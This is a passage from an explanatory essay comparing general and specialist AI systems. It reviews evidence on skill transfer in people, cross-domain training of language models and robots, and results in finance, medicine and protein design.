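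Von Wendt acknowledges this kind of danger but answers that narrow AI usually needs people to choose the problem and apply the results, so controlling it means controlling those people. That is difficult, but governments already try to control what people do with explosives and dangerous viruses.

When many programs interact, it is less clear which ones to control. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Regulators found that one automated program began selling a huge number of futures contracts with no limit on price or time, and that high-speed trading programs then bought and resold many of those contracts among themselves. All of these programs would have complied with a rule restricting each one to financial trading.

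## How far skill carries over from one domain to another

If different tasks share hidden subproblems, as Yudkowsky argues, practice at one should improve performance at others. Psychologists have looked for this effect in people for more than a century.

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking every word containing both an *e* and an *s* on a printed page, then tested them on other pairs of letters once they had become much faster. According to Thorndike's later summary, speed on the unpractised tasks improved only 39 percent as much as speed on the practised one, and accuracy only 25 percent as much. People who practised estimating the areas of small rectangles also got better with larger ones, but only 30 percent as much. Woodworth and Thorndike concluded in the first of the study's three parts that practice spreads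 only where two tasks share identical elements, and that it can even make someone worse at a similar task.

"Identical elements" is a vague phrase, since a supporter of the theory can always find a shared element after practice on one task has helped with another. But the theory predicts that transfer fades as tasks become less alike, and later research mostly supports this.

### Chess, music and memory training

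Parents and schools often hope that chess or music lessons will make children better at other subjects. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have tested this in a series of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They measure effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.34 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

Sala and Gobet's 2016 meta-analysis found an average benefit from chess lessons, but most of the studies lacked an active control group, in which children spend the same time on another engaging activity. Those studies could not show whether the benefit came from chess or from the excitement of doing something new. Sala and Gobet then ran their own experiment with 233 schoolchildren. Some had 25 hours of chess, some played draughts and some did nothing extra. The three groups showed no significant difference in mathematical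 problem-solving afterward.

As with chess, the effect of music training depended on study design. In 2020, Sala and Gobet found an effect of about 0.2 in studies with neither random assignment nor active controls, and about zero in better-designed ones. *Near and far transfer*, a critique of that analysis, reports a significant effect in the same data. It argues that Sala and Gobet removed near-transfer results from the music studies but not from the studies with active control groups. So the question seems less settled for music than for chess.

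Training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, improves performance on similar memory tasks but has almost no effect on intelligence or schoolwork. It had looked like a better candidate for transfer because so many tasks depend on working memory. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet) combined results from 2,375 children and found small to medium improvements on other memory tasks, which were larger the more those tasks resembled the training. The effect on intelligence and schoolwork was 0.001 in studies with active controls. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) found similar near-zero effects across 50 studies of one commercial programme. *Near and far transfer in cognitive training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues) pooled earlier meta-analyses and found that the average effect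 on tasks unlike the training was zero after correcting for placebo effects and unpublished failures.

This counts against the claims of brain-training companies, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a language model's general training is more like a whole education than a course of chess lessons. A nine-year-old has already spent years learning to think, and 25 hours of chess adds very little. Broader and longer training does seem to carry over. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that an extra year of school raises a person's IQ score by one to five points.

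### Correlated abilities

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic and at rotating shapes in their heads. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and called the common factor *g*. It often accounts for nearly half of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of mental tests.

The g factor shows that a person's score on one test helps to predict their score on another. It does not prove far transfer, which requires that raising one score raises the other. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, but nobody expects pull-ups to strengthen their legs. Good health could explain why arm and leg strength are correlated, just as schooling or some property of the brain could explain why test scores are.

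An experiment by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon shows that skill at one task can fail to carry over to a very similar one. They had a student practise memorising strings of digits for about 230 hours. He went from remembering seven digits to 79, mostly by treating groups of digits as running times. When they switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

Language models have correlated abilities too. A large model with a lot of training beats a small one at almost everything, and would do so even if learning one subject didn't help with any other. To find out whether learning mathematics helps with programming, researchers have to change the training.

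### Building a transfer experiment

The usual method is to train one copy of a model on domain A and another on domains A and B, then test both on A. The researchers also have to decide what to hold constant. Suppose a company wants a model that translates Portuguese, and gets these (invented) results:

| Training examples | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 Portuguese | 70% |
| 10,000 Portuguese and 10,000 Spanish | 74% |
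| 20,000 Portuguese | 78% |

Spanish examples improve the result by four points when both copies have the same number of Portuguese examples, but worsen it by four points when both have the same total number of examples.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared training on one domain with training on six, keeping the data from the target domain the same. They took 3,000 examples from each domain: mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables, and simulation, where the model has to work out what a program does without running it. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on either one domain's 3,000 examples or all 18,000. The mixed training matched or beat single-domain training on tests of the target domain.

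The mixed model had the same target examples but six times as many examples in total. So the experiment shows that the outside examples did little harm and sometimes helped, but not that they were worth as much as extra target examples. The choice of which saved version to test may also have favoured the mixed model. For each run, the researchers used the version with the best average score over 13 tasks from all six domains. A model trained only on logic may have been better at logic at another point in its training.

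Transfer is harder to demonstrate when the total amount of training is held constant. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B for 200 steps each, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. If the program sampled the problems evenly, the second copy practised about a tenth less mathematics. Yet it scored 46.2 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 33.1 percent for the first copy and 14.3 percent for the model before this training. It also beat the first copy on three other sets of mathematics problems, though by less than a point on the easiest.

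This is probably the best evidence here that practice in another domain can help more than extra practice in the target domain. The experiment needs repeating, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the comparison uses only one training run of each kind.

### Mathematics, code and puzzles

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to train a mathematics model on physics, finance and the humanities as well. They collected about 230,000 questions from the web and trained Qwen2.5 models either on all of them or only on the mathematical ones. At seven billion parameters, the mathematics-only model scored slightly higher on a group of mathematics tests, averaging 49.1 percent against 48.5. At 14 billion, the broadly trained model scored higher, averaging 53.9 percent against 48.6.

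In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried different combinations of mathematics, code and logic puzzles on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. These are its average scores:

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
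| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |

Adding mathematics to the training raised the code specialist's score by about one point, and adding puzzles raised the mathematics specialist's score by about two. But adding mathematics lowered the puzzle specialist's score by 12 points. Much of the puzzle specialist's lead came from "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying. Training on those puzzles alone raised the model's score on them to 94 percent. They all follow much the same form, so a narrow shortcut works well and training in other domains helps little.

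Some of the apparent transfer in the table is probably the model learning how to present an answer. Code training raised the original model's score from 0.3 to 31.2 percent on Zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to match people with houses, pets and so on. But a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions improved only from 31.5 to 32.1 percent after code training.

### One domain after another

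A developer can also train a model on one domain at a time, but the model may lose what it learned in earlier domains. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Nvidia's models in five stages of reinforcement learning. They trained the models first to give answers that people would prefer, then to follow precise instructions, and then in mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering.

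Later training stages rarely did much damage to earlier skills. One of the eight-billion-parameter models scored 90.2 on AIME 2024 after the mathematics stage, 89.1 after the programming stage and 89.5 at the end. Wang and colleagues think reinforcement learning helps preserve old skills because the model learns from its own attempts, so it keeps using and strengthening old methods that still earn rewards. They also kept prompts from different stages as distinct as possible and moved from general subjects to specialised ones.

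The largest transfer came from the stage on people's preferences, which included no mathematics or competitive programming but raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 56.7 to 67.2. The mathematics stage added less than a point to the same score. In the preference stage, the model had learned to ramble and repeat itself less, which left it more room to finish its reasoning. Keeping to the point is a shared subproblem in Yudkowsky's sense.

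These results show that one model can accumulate several skills. Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained on mathematics in all five stages, so the results don't show which of the two would be better at mathematics.

### When training makes a model worse

Other researchers have found larger losses. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. Individual results varied widely, with eight models getting worse even in their own domains and one gaining 24 points outside its domain.

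In separate runs, Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on 40,000 problems in mathematics, 40,000 in code and 40,000 in a mixture of subjects that require more background knowledge. Training on mathematics improved the model's programming but hurt its performance on tasks such as medical and legal questions. They concluded that skills carry over when two domains call for similar reasoning. However, when they repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, its average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points.

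A specialist system can lose skill in other domains without doing worse in its own. Such losses matter more for a general system, because its makers have to train it in all those domains and keep training in one from reducing its skill in another.

One cause is conflicting rewards. In the Nvidia project, training on people's preferences lowered the model's score for following precise instructions from 70.8 to 50.1. A person may prefer a thorough answer even when the instructions were to write exactly three sentences. The next stage rewarded following instructions exactly, which raised the score to 90.4 but lowered the model's score on a test of which answers people would prefer by about two points.

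Narrow training can also spoil the form of a model's answers. After Li and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number with simple arithmetic, its average programming score fell from 67.5 to 29.6. In another test, they changed only the standard wording around each question given to a model trained on knights and knaves puzzles. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 73.2 to 1.8. The new wording can't have erased nearly all of the model's mathematical ability, so a low score after training may be a poor measure of what a model can still do.

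Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They treat reasoning as a choice of strategy followed by an attempt to carry it out. Training strengthens the strategies that worked on the practice problems. Let *S* be the set of strategies that training favours for a new problem, and let *p*(*z*) be the original model's chance of choosing strategy *z*. In their idealised model, training removes every strategy outside *S* and changes the chance of each one inside it to

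*p*(*z*) / *p*(*S*),

where *p*(*S*) is the original chance of choosing any strategy in *S*.

Suppose a model facing a new problem would write equations 50 percent of the time, try small cases 30 percent of the time and check every possibility 20 percent of the time. Mathematics training favours the first two methods. After training, the model uses only those two, in the same proportion as before, so it tries small cases 30/80 = 37.5 percent of the time. This helps if only small cases will solve the problem, but if the problem can only be solved by checking every possibility, the model can no longer solve it.

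Real training has a similar but weaker effect. In 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, Qwen3-14B used an average of 3.24 identifiable strategies per question before mathematics training and 2.66 after it. About an eighth of the answers after training used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the attempts at the same question before training, so the model may also have found some new methods.

Which training subjects help depends partly on the starting model. Training on the same mathematics problems lowered Qwen's score on a test of using software tools from 30.9 to 22.7 but raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 43.3 to 52.6. The reverse happened on a planning test, where Qwen improved and Gemma got worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a mixture of subjects that helped one model will help another.

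The training method matters too. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate worked solutions instead of learning from its own attempts, it scored 63.0 percent on AIME 2024, well above either reinforcement-learning model. But its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.4 to 18.8 and its tool-use score fell to 4.1. It lost more outside math than the other models in the experiment.

### Robots that learn from other robots

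Robots should benefit from transfer because their training data is so slow to collect. A person often has to guide the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the resulting data may not suit another robot with a different arm or camera.

In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project, a large collaboration that included Google DeepMind, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. It trained a small model called RT-1-X on part of this data and compared it with models that laboratories had built for their own robots. Where a laboratory had little data, RT-1-X beat the local model in four cases out of five, and its average success rate was about 50 percent higher.

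The result was different for a robot with plenty of data. On familiar tasks with Google's robot, a model trained only on that robot's data succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a pooled model of the same design. A far larger pooled model, RT-2-X, succeeded 91 percent of the time. This fits the finite-capacity argument, because the smaller pooled model seems to have lacked the capacity to learn from all the robots' data. But RT-2-X had also been trained on text and images from the web, so its size may not fully explain the improvement.

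Even RT-2-X had no advantage on those familiar tasks. But on skills that appeared in another robot's recordings and not in the Google robot's own, it succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a similar model trained without the pooled data. Removing the other robot's recordings lowered RT-2-X's success rate to 43 percent, which is good evidence that skills transferred between the two machines.

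More recent projects have trained robots to do much longer and more varied tasks. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 (2025) to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only 2.4 percent of the examples in its first phase of training came from mobile robots doing household tasks. Versions trained without recordings from other kinds of robot did noticeably worse in unfamiliar homes.

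*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compares general models with specialists more directly. The general models learned from about 1,700 hours of robot data, while each specialist learned a single task from scratch. The people running the robots in real-world trials didn't know which model they were testing. Without further training, the general models didn't consistently beat the specialists. After fine-tuning on the task, they generally did, and they could learn a new task with a fifth to a third of the data a model starting from scratch would need.

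The fine-tuned models were specialists by the time they won, but their advantage came from training on other tasks. That advantage was larger when the researchers changed the conditions, for example by moving the robot to a different station, so practice on many tasks may help most when the target task keeps varying.

### When outside training pays off

The robot results suggest that outside training helps most when a system has few examples of its target, but a shortage of examples isn't enough by itself. In the six-domain experiment by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, every target had 3,000 examples, yet mathematics, programming and science gained much more from training on the other domains than logic, simulation and tables did. The researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier training had included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice in other domains could help it use that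 material, while it had to learn logic puzzles by training on them directly.

If puzzles improve a model's mathematics by helping it use mathematics it has already read, the improvement is partly due to that earlier reading, which weakens some of the evidence for far transfer. A specialist that starts from the same model could get much of the same benefit by practising mathematics directly.

Training in other domains helped more on easier mathematics and programming tests than on hard ones. One exception is BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen3-14B originally solved on only 3.8 percent of attempts. Mathematics training raised this to 9.9 percent, and training on a mixture of mathematics and code raised it to 11.2 percent. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 34 percent of the problems at least once, and the model with mixed training solved 67 percent.

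The training problems that most improve a model in one domain may not be the ones that most help it in others. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of an ordinary set, its AIME score rose by 5.9 points, but its score on a set of fairly easy programming problems fell by 9.2 points. That trade makes sense for a developer who only cares about difficult mathematics, but probably not for one who hopes mathematics training will improve a model's programming.

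Larger models may benefit more from training on a mixture of domains because they have more capacity to learn what the domains don't share. The broad training in *General-Reasoner* slightly lowered the smaller model's mathematics score and raised the larger one's by more than five points. This is weak evidence because it comes from two model sizes with one run each. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in their training domain than outside it, but they tested how well a specialist does in other domains. A model whose mathematics training helps it little in law could still improve at mathematics by also training on some code.

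## Broad knowledge against domain data in finance, medicine and protein science

A general system might gain an edge from broader knowledge as well as from practice in other domains, like the wheat forecaster that reads the news. This knowledge should be an advantage in finance and medicine, since share prices and illnesses depend on many kinds of facts. It looks less promising in protein science, because a protein's shape depends mostly on its own chemical sequence, and specialists can train on enormous databases of sequences.

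### Financial text

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Its engineers collected 363 billion tokens of news, company filings and other financial documents, added 345 billion tokens of general text, and trained the model for about 53 days on 512 processors. On five public tests of financial language, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5, compared with 54.4 for BLOOM, an open general model more than three times its size. On a private test of judging the tone of company news, it scored about 80, while no general model tested scored above 21.

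OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran it on the public tests and compared the results with Bloomberg's published scores. They also listed the scores of much smaller models that other researchers had trained for one test each:

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the test |
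|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial posts and headlines | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in loan agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 69 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT in three of the four comparisons, by far the most on questions about company reports. Those questions require several steps of arithmetic on figures from a table, so GPT-4's lead probably came more from better reasoning than from wider knowledge of the economy. The comparison was also unequal, because OpenAI almost certainly spent far more on training than Bloomberg did, though it has never published GPT-4's size. BloombergGPT had beaten the general models with budgets closer to its own.

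Both models compare poorly with the small models in the last column. BERT, a small language model from 2018, beat GPT-4 by nine points on gold headlines, and an even simpler statistical model beat it by 26 points on names. Bloomberg trained its model on finance but gave it only a few examples of each task, whereas the small models were trained on the exact task.

More recent specialist models usually start from a general model. Fin-R1 (2025), from a team led by researchers at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, is a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was fine-tuned on about 60,000 worked solutions, many of them written by the general model DeepSeek-R1. Fin-R1 scored 85 on the same kind of linked questions about company reports, three points more than DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times its size. But DeepSeek-R1 had the higher average across five financial tests,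 78.2 to Fin-R1's 75.2.

The Finance Agent Benchmark (2025) is closer to an analyst's job. Its 537 questions require a model to find the right company filings, extract figures and calculate with them. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in the original study, 46.8 percent, at an average cost of $3.79 per question. Anthropic reported 60.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Both are general models. No financial specialist of similar size was tested, so the scores show how quickly general systems are improving at this work, but not whether a well-funded specialist would beat them.

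### Medical exams

Google built Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on about 193,000 multiple-choice medical questions and 64 examples of longer answers. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions styled after the US medical licensing exam. Google's first medical model, the 540-billion-parameter Med-PaLM, had scored 67.2 percent a few months before. Google didn't publish the size of Med-PaLM 2.

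Later that year, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft asked whether GPT-4 could do better without any medical fine-tuning. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes Medprompt, a test-time strategy, meaning a procedure for getting better answers from a finished model. GPT-4 first worked through MedQA's practice questions, and a program saved its reasoning whenever the answer was right. For each exam question, the program found the five most similar practice questions and showed them to GPT-4 with the saved reasoning. It asked the exam question several times, with the options in a different order each time to cancel out any preference for, say, option B, and took the most common answer.

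Medprompt raised GPT-4's score on one set of medical questions from 81.7 to 90.2 percent. With Medprompt, GPT-4 gave 27 percent fewer wrong answers than Med-PaLM 2 on that set, and it also scored higher on the other eight sets in the comparison.

This is good evidence that a general model already had the medical knowledge the exam requires. It's weaker evidence against specialisation, because Medprompt let GPT-4 look up examples from the exam's own practice questions, and Med-PaLM 2 had been trained on such questions. Nori and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice questions. In Google's earlier comparison of written answers to patients' questions, doctors had preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other doctors on eight of nine criteria.

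The next general models needed less elaborate prompting. In a 2024 follow-up study, Microsoft researchers found that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96 percent on MedQA with a plain prompt, and that adding worked examples tended to worsen its performance. Its training had apparently built in much of the step-by-step reasoning that Medprompt was needed to elicit from GPT-4.

Comparing a model before and after medical training better shows the value of specialising. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared medical language models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When the models saw three examples before each question, the medical version was significantly better in 12.1 percent of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2 percent, and about equal in the rest. Many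 earlier claims of improvement seem to have come from giving both models a prompt that suited the medical one.

Medical training can still improve a general model. Google's MedGemma (2025), a 27-billion-parameter general model given further medical training, scored 87.7 percent on MedQA, up from about 75 percent before that training. Google says this is within three points of DeepSeek-R1, at about a tenth of the cost per answer. That makes the model useful to a clinic that wants to run one on its own computers, even though larger general models have more medical knowledge.

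### Hospital work

Two studies from the same group at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, reached nearly opposite conclusions within weeks of each other in late 2025. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* tested two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items came from MedQA and from HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. All three general models beat the clinical tools. GPT-5 did best, though it may have had a slight advantage because its maker, OpenAI, also created HealthBench.

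*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, tested models on a hospital's records. The models read a patient's notes and predicted whether the patient would die or return to hospital within 30 days, how long the stay would last, which other illnesses the patient had, and whether the insurer would refuse to pay. The researchers also built a family of specialist models called Lang1, trained on 80 billion tokens of clinical notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text.

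The measure was the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so guessing gives 50 percent. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialist models scored between 36.6 and 71.7 percent on four of the five tasks. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with one billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.6 to 6.8 percentage points. It also beat a general model 671 times its size that had not been fine-tuned.

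A patient may be readmitted because nobody at home can change a dressing, or because the nearest pharmacy closed. Broad knowledge of such problems doesn't reveal whether a particular patient has them, and the general models were given the same notes as Lang1. But Lang1 had also learned from the hospital's records how often such details had led to a readmission in the past, which textbooks don't report. The study doesn't rule out that the largest commercial models would do better than Lang1 if the hospital could fine-tune them on its records too.

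### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, mostly drawn from 20 kinds in living things. The chain folds up in water, and its shape largely determines what the protein can do. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its amino acids.

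A protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. If each of the 99 links in a chain of 100 amino acids could bend in just three ways, there would be 3⁹⁹ possible shapes, or about 10⁴⁷. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, avoids this search by using evidence from evolution. It first looks up related proteins in other species. Suppose the 12th amino acid in a chain has a positive charge and the 80th a negative one, and the two attract each other in the folded protein. A mutation that makes the 12th negative may ruin the protein unless the 80th becomes positive. So if the two positions keep changing together across thousands of species, they probably touch.

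The network stores these clues in two tables, one for the related sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Over 48 rounds, it uses each table to update the other. Some updates consider three amino acids at a time. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart, so the network adjusts its entry for A and C to fit. The final part of the network shifts and rotates each amino acid into position in three dimensions. AlphaFold then feeds its answer back through the network to refine it.

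In CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes that the organisers kept secret, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entrant's was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had determined over half a century.

Hardly any of this machinery would help with an unrelated task, so AlphaFold fits the classic picture of a specialist designed for its problem. Later research suggests that the data matter more than the design. Apple's SimpleFold (2025) dropped the triangle updates and mostly used the same kind of layers as a language model. It was trained on about nine million protein shapes, most of them predicted by other models, and it still predicted shapes well.

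Specialist models can also learn from protein sequences alone. Biohub, a research organisation, trained its model ESMC on billions of them, according to *ESMC 6B hf*. Such a model learns to fill in amino acids that have been hidden from a chain, much as a language model learns to predict words. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), models of this kind group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water, without being taught any chemistry. They can also predict which mutations a protein will tolerate, and have guided researchers to antibodies that bind more tightly.

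Those findings limit what wider knowledge can add. A general model may have learned from a textbook that oily amino acids tend to be in the interior of a folded protein, but a specialist model can learn that from enough sequences, along with many regularities that no textbook mentions.

### GPT-6 as a protein designer

Designing a protein reverses the problem, because the designer starts with a job and needs a shape and sequence that will do it. One common job is for a small protein to stick to a chosen spot on a larger one, where it could block a signal that causes disease. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, designs shapes for this purpose. It starts with amino acids scattered at random and repeatedly nudges them towards a plausible protein, as image generators turn noise into a picture.

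On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that its general models could do some of this work. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the models design structures and sequences "using reasoning and code". *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes how one model designed a protein to bind IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. The model first suggested ways the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids suited to those arrangements. Researchers could also specify features in ordinary language, such as how many coils the protein should have.

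That approach is close to what Yudkowsky's argument predicts. The model combined chemistry, geometry and programming, and nobody had built it for proteins.

OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of GPT-6.2's small proteins and tested them against five targets. Thirty-five, or 10.9 percent, showed signs of binding, including at least one for each target. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but a specialist model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids to produce them. Two other specialist models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, then screened the candidates before Onava made any.

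In another experiment, GPT-6.2 chose the amino acids for proteins whose shape was already known to work. 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, reports 75 successes out of 88 for the cancer-related protein MDM2, 26 out of 42 for VEGF-A, which helps blood vessels grow, and 8 out of 59 for the immune protein PD-1. GPT-6.2 had changed about half of the amino acids in a typical VEGF-A binder but only 15 percent in a typical PD-1 binder, so its worst results came where it had changed the least. Some targets seem to be much harder to design for than others. GPT-6.2 did well with antibodies, where 128 of 182 redesigns bound to their target.

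OpenAI also compared its models with specialists on tests that need no laboratory. The figures below come from Faisal and from the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026):

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment (MotifBench) | 43.7% | RFdiffusion, 27.8% |
| Designing a protein with a requested overall fold | 18.9% | Proteina, 17.1% |
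| Fitting a drug-like molecule into a protein (PoseBusters) | 93% | DiffDock-L, 50% |
| Predicting a whole shape from its sequence (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 | ESMFold2, 0.93 |

An internal research model that OpenAI hasn't released achieved the MotifBench result. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI had announced for public use, scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that benchmark. The best general system had therefore overtaken RFdiffusion by late 2026, while GPT-6.2 had roughly caught up with it.

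These wins might look smaller against newer or stronger specialists. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and Baker's laboratory has since produced newer versions. DiffDock-L is a weak comparison on PoseBusters, where Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 got about 76 percent right in 2024. The structures in some of the tests were also public, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised some answers. Memorisation is a less plausible explanation for the laboratory results, because training data can't show whether a new protein binds.

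### Comparing hit rates

The original RFdiffusion study by Joseph Watson and colleagues (2023) tested 95 designs against each of five targets and reported that 19 percent of the designs bound their targets. GPT-6.2's 10.9 percent is clearly lower, and the difference is probably not due to chance alone, since a sample of 322 has a margin of error of only three or four points either way.

RFdiffusion also relied on other specialised models. One chose the amino acids for its shapes, and AlphaFold screened the results. Each study therefore tested a general or specialised shape designer together with other specialised models, and the screening tools available to OpenAI were three years newer than those used with RFdiffusion.

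A stricter screen can double the hit rate without any improvement in the designs. If a model produces 10,000 designs, of which 100 would bind, a loose screen might keep 60 of the good designs and 495 of the bad ones, so 10.8 percent of the proteins tested in the laboratory would bind. A strict screen might keep only 30 good designs and 99 bad ones, which would raise the hit rate to 23.3 percent. OpenAI makes this point about its own result, 凤凰网 reports, and adds that studies define binding differently. In the RFdiffusion study, a design counted as a success if its signal reached at least half that of a protein already known to bind.

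The two studies also used different sets of targets, with only PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA in common. GPT-6.2 had nine successes on those three and 26 on VEGF-A and IL-17A. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, GPT-6.2's hit rate on the shared three was around 5 percent, which makes the specialist's lead look larger than the overall figures do.

Specialists have also achieved success rates above 19 percent. In 2025, BindCraft, which uses AlphaFold to design binders, reported rates between 10 and 100 percent, depending on the target.

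General systems can raise their hit rate by using the specialists' tools. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, put the working knowledge needed for a design project into one long prompt, then let Anthropic's Claude run the project with existing protein-design software. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 proteins, or 27 percent, bound their targets, with successes on 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. This rate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, for the same reasons. But a company that wants a binder has no reason to keep its general model from using specialist tools such as RFdiffusion, so the strongest system in practice may be a general one that uses them.

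### Where the general model falls down

GPT-6 did worst at predicting a protein's whole shape, the problem AlphaFold was built to solve. The score runs from 0 to 1, and two proteins that score above 0.5 generally have the same overall fold. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38, so it usually got even the rough arrangement wrong, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93.

A model can design proteins without being able to predict how proteins fold in general, because a designer can choose the easy cases. It can stick to a bundle of coils that follows well-known rules, while a predictor has to handle whatever proteins evolution produced.

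Other tests show the same weakness. *BioMatrix* (2026) presents models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on text and on protein sequences and structures. They matched or beat larger specialists at tasks such as describing a protein's function, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 could not handle them. Those two date from early 2025, and their successors have improved. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), newer general models looked for known functional regions in a protein using only its sequence, and for mutations that would disable an enzyme. The results were promising, and the researchers called the ability "intriguing", but they didn't compare it with specialised methods.

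Intern-S1-Pro, the general model that easily beat a specialist biology model on a protein task, was trained on the same underlying data as the specialist. GPT-6's difficulty with protein folding may therefore come more from training on too few protein structures than from being a general model.

### Written knowledge and measured data

Medical exams test knowledge that doctors have written down, and most of what a company reports to its shareholders is also text. A general language model has already been trained on a large part of both, and the extra text that a specialist can buy or collect mostly repeats it. BloombergGPT was trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text, but a larger model with better reasoning could make up for lacking most of that data.

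A protein's shape is different because people measured it and rarely described it in words. A biologist's paper may explain what an enzyme does, but the positions of its several thousand atoms are in a database, and a model can't learn them by reading about enzymes. It also can't learn what is in Lang1's hospital records by reading about medicine, because those records, though they are text, describe what happened to particular patients.

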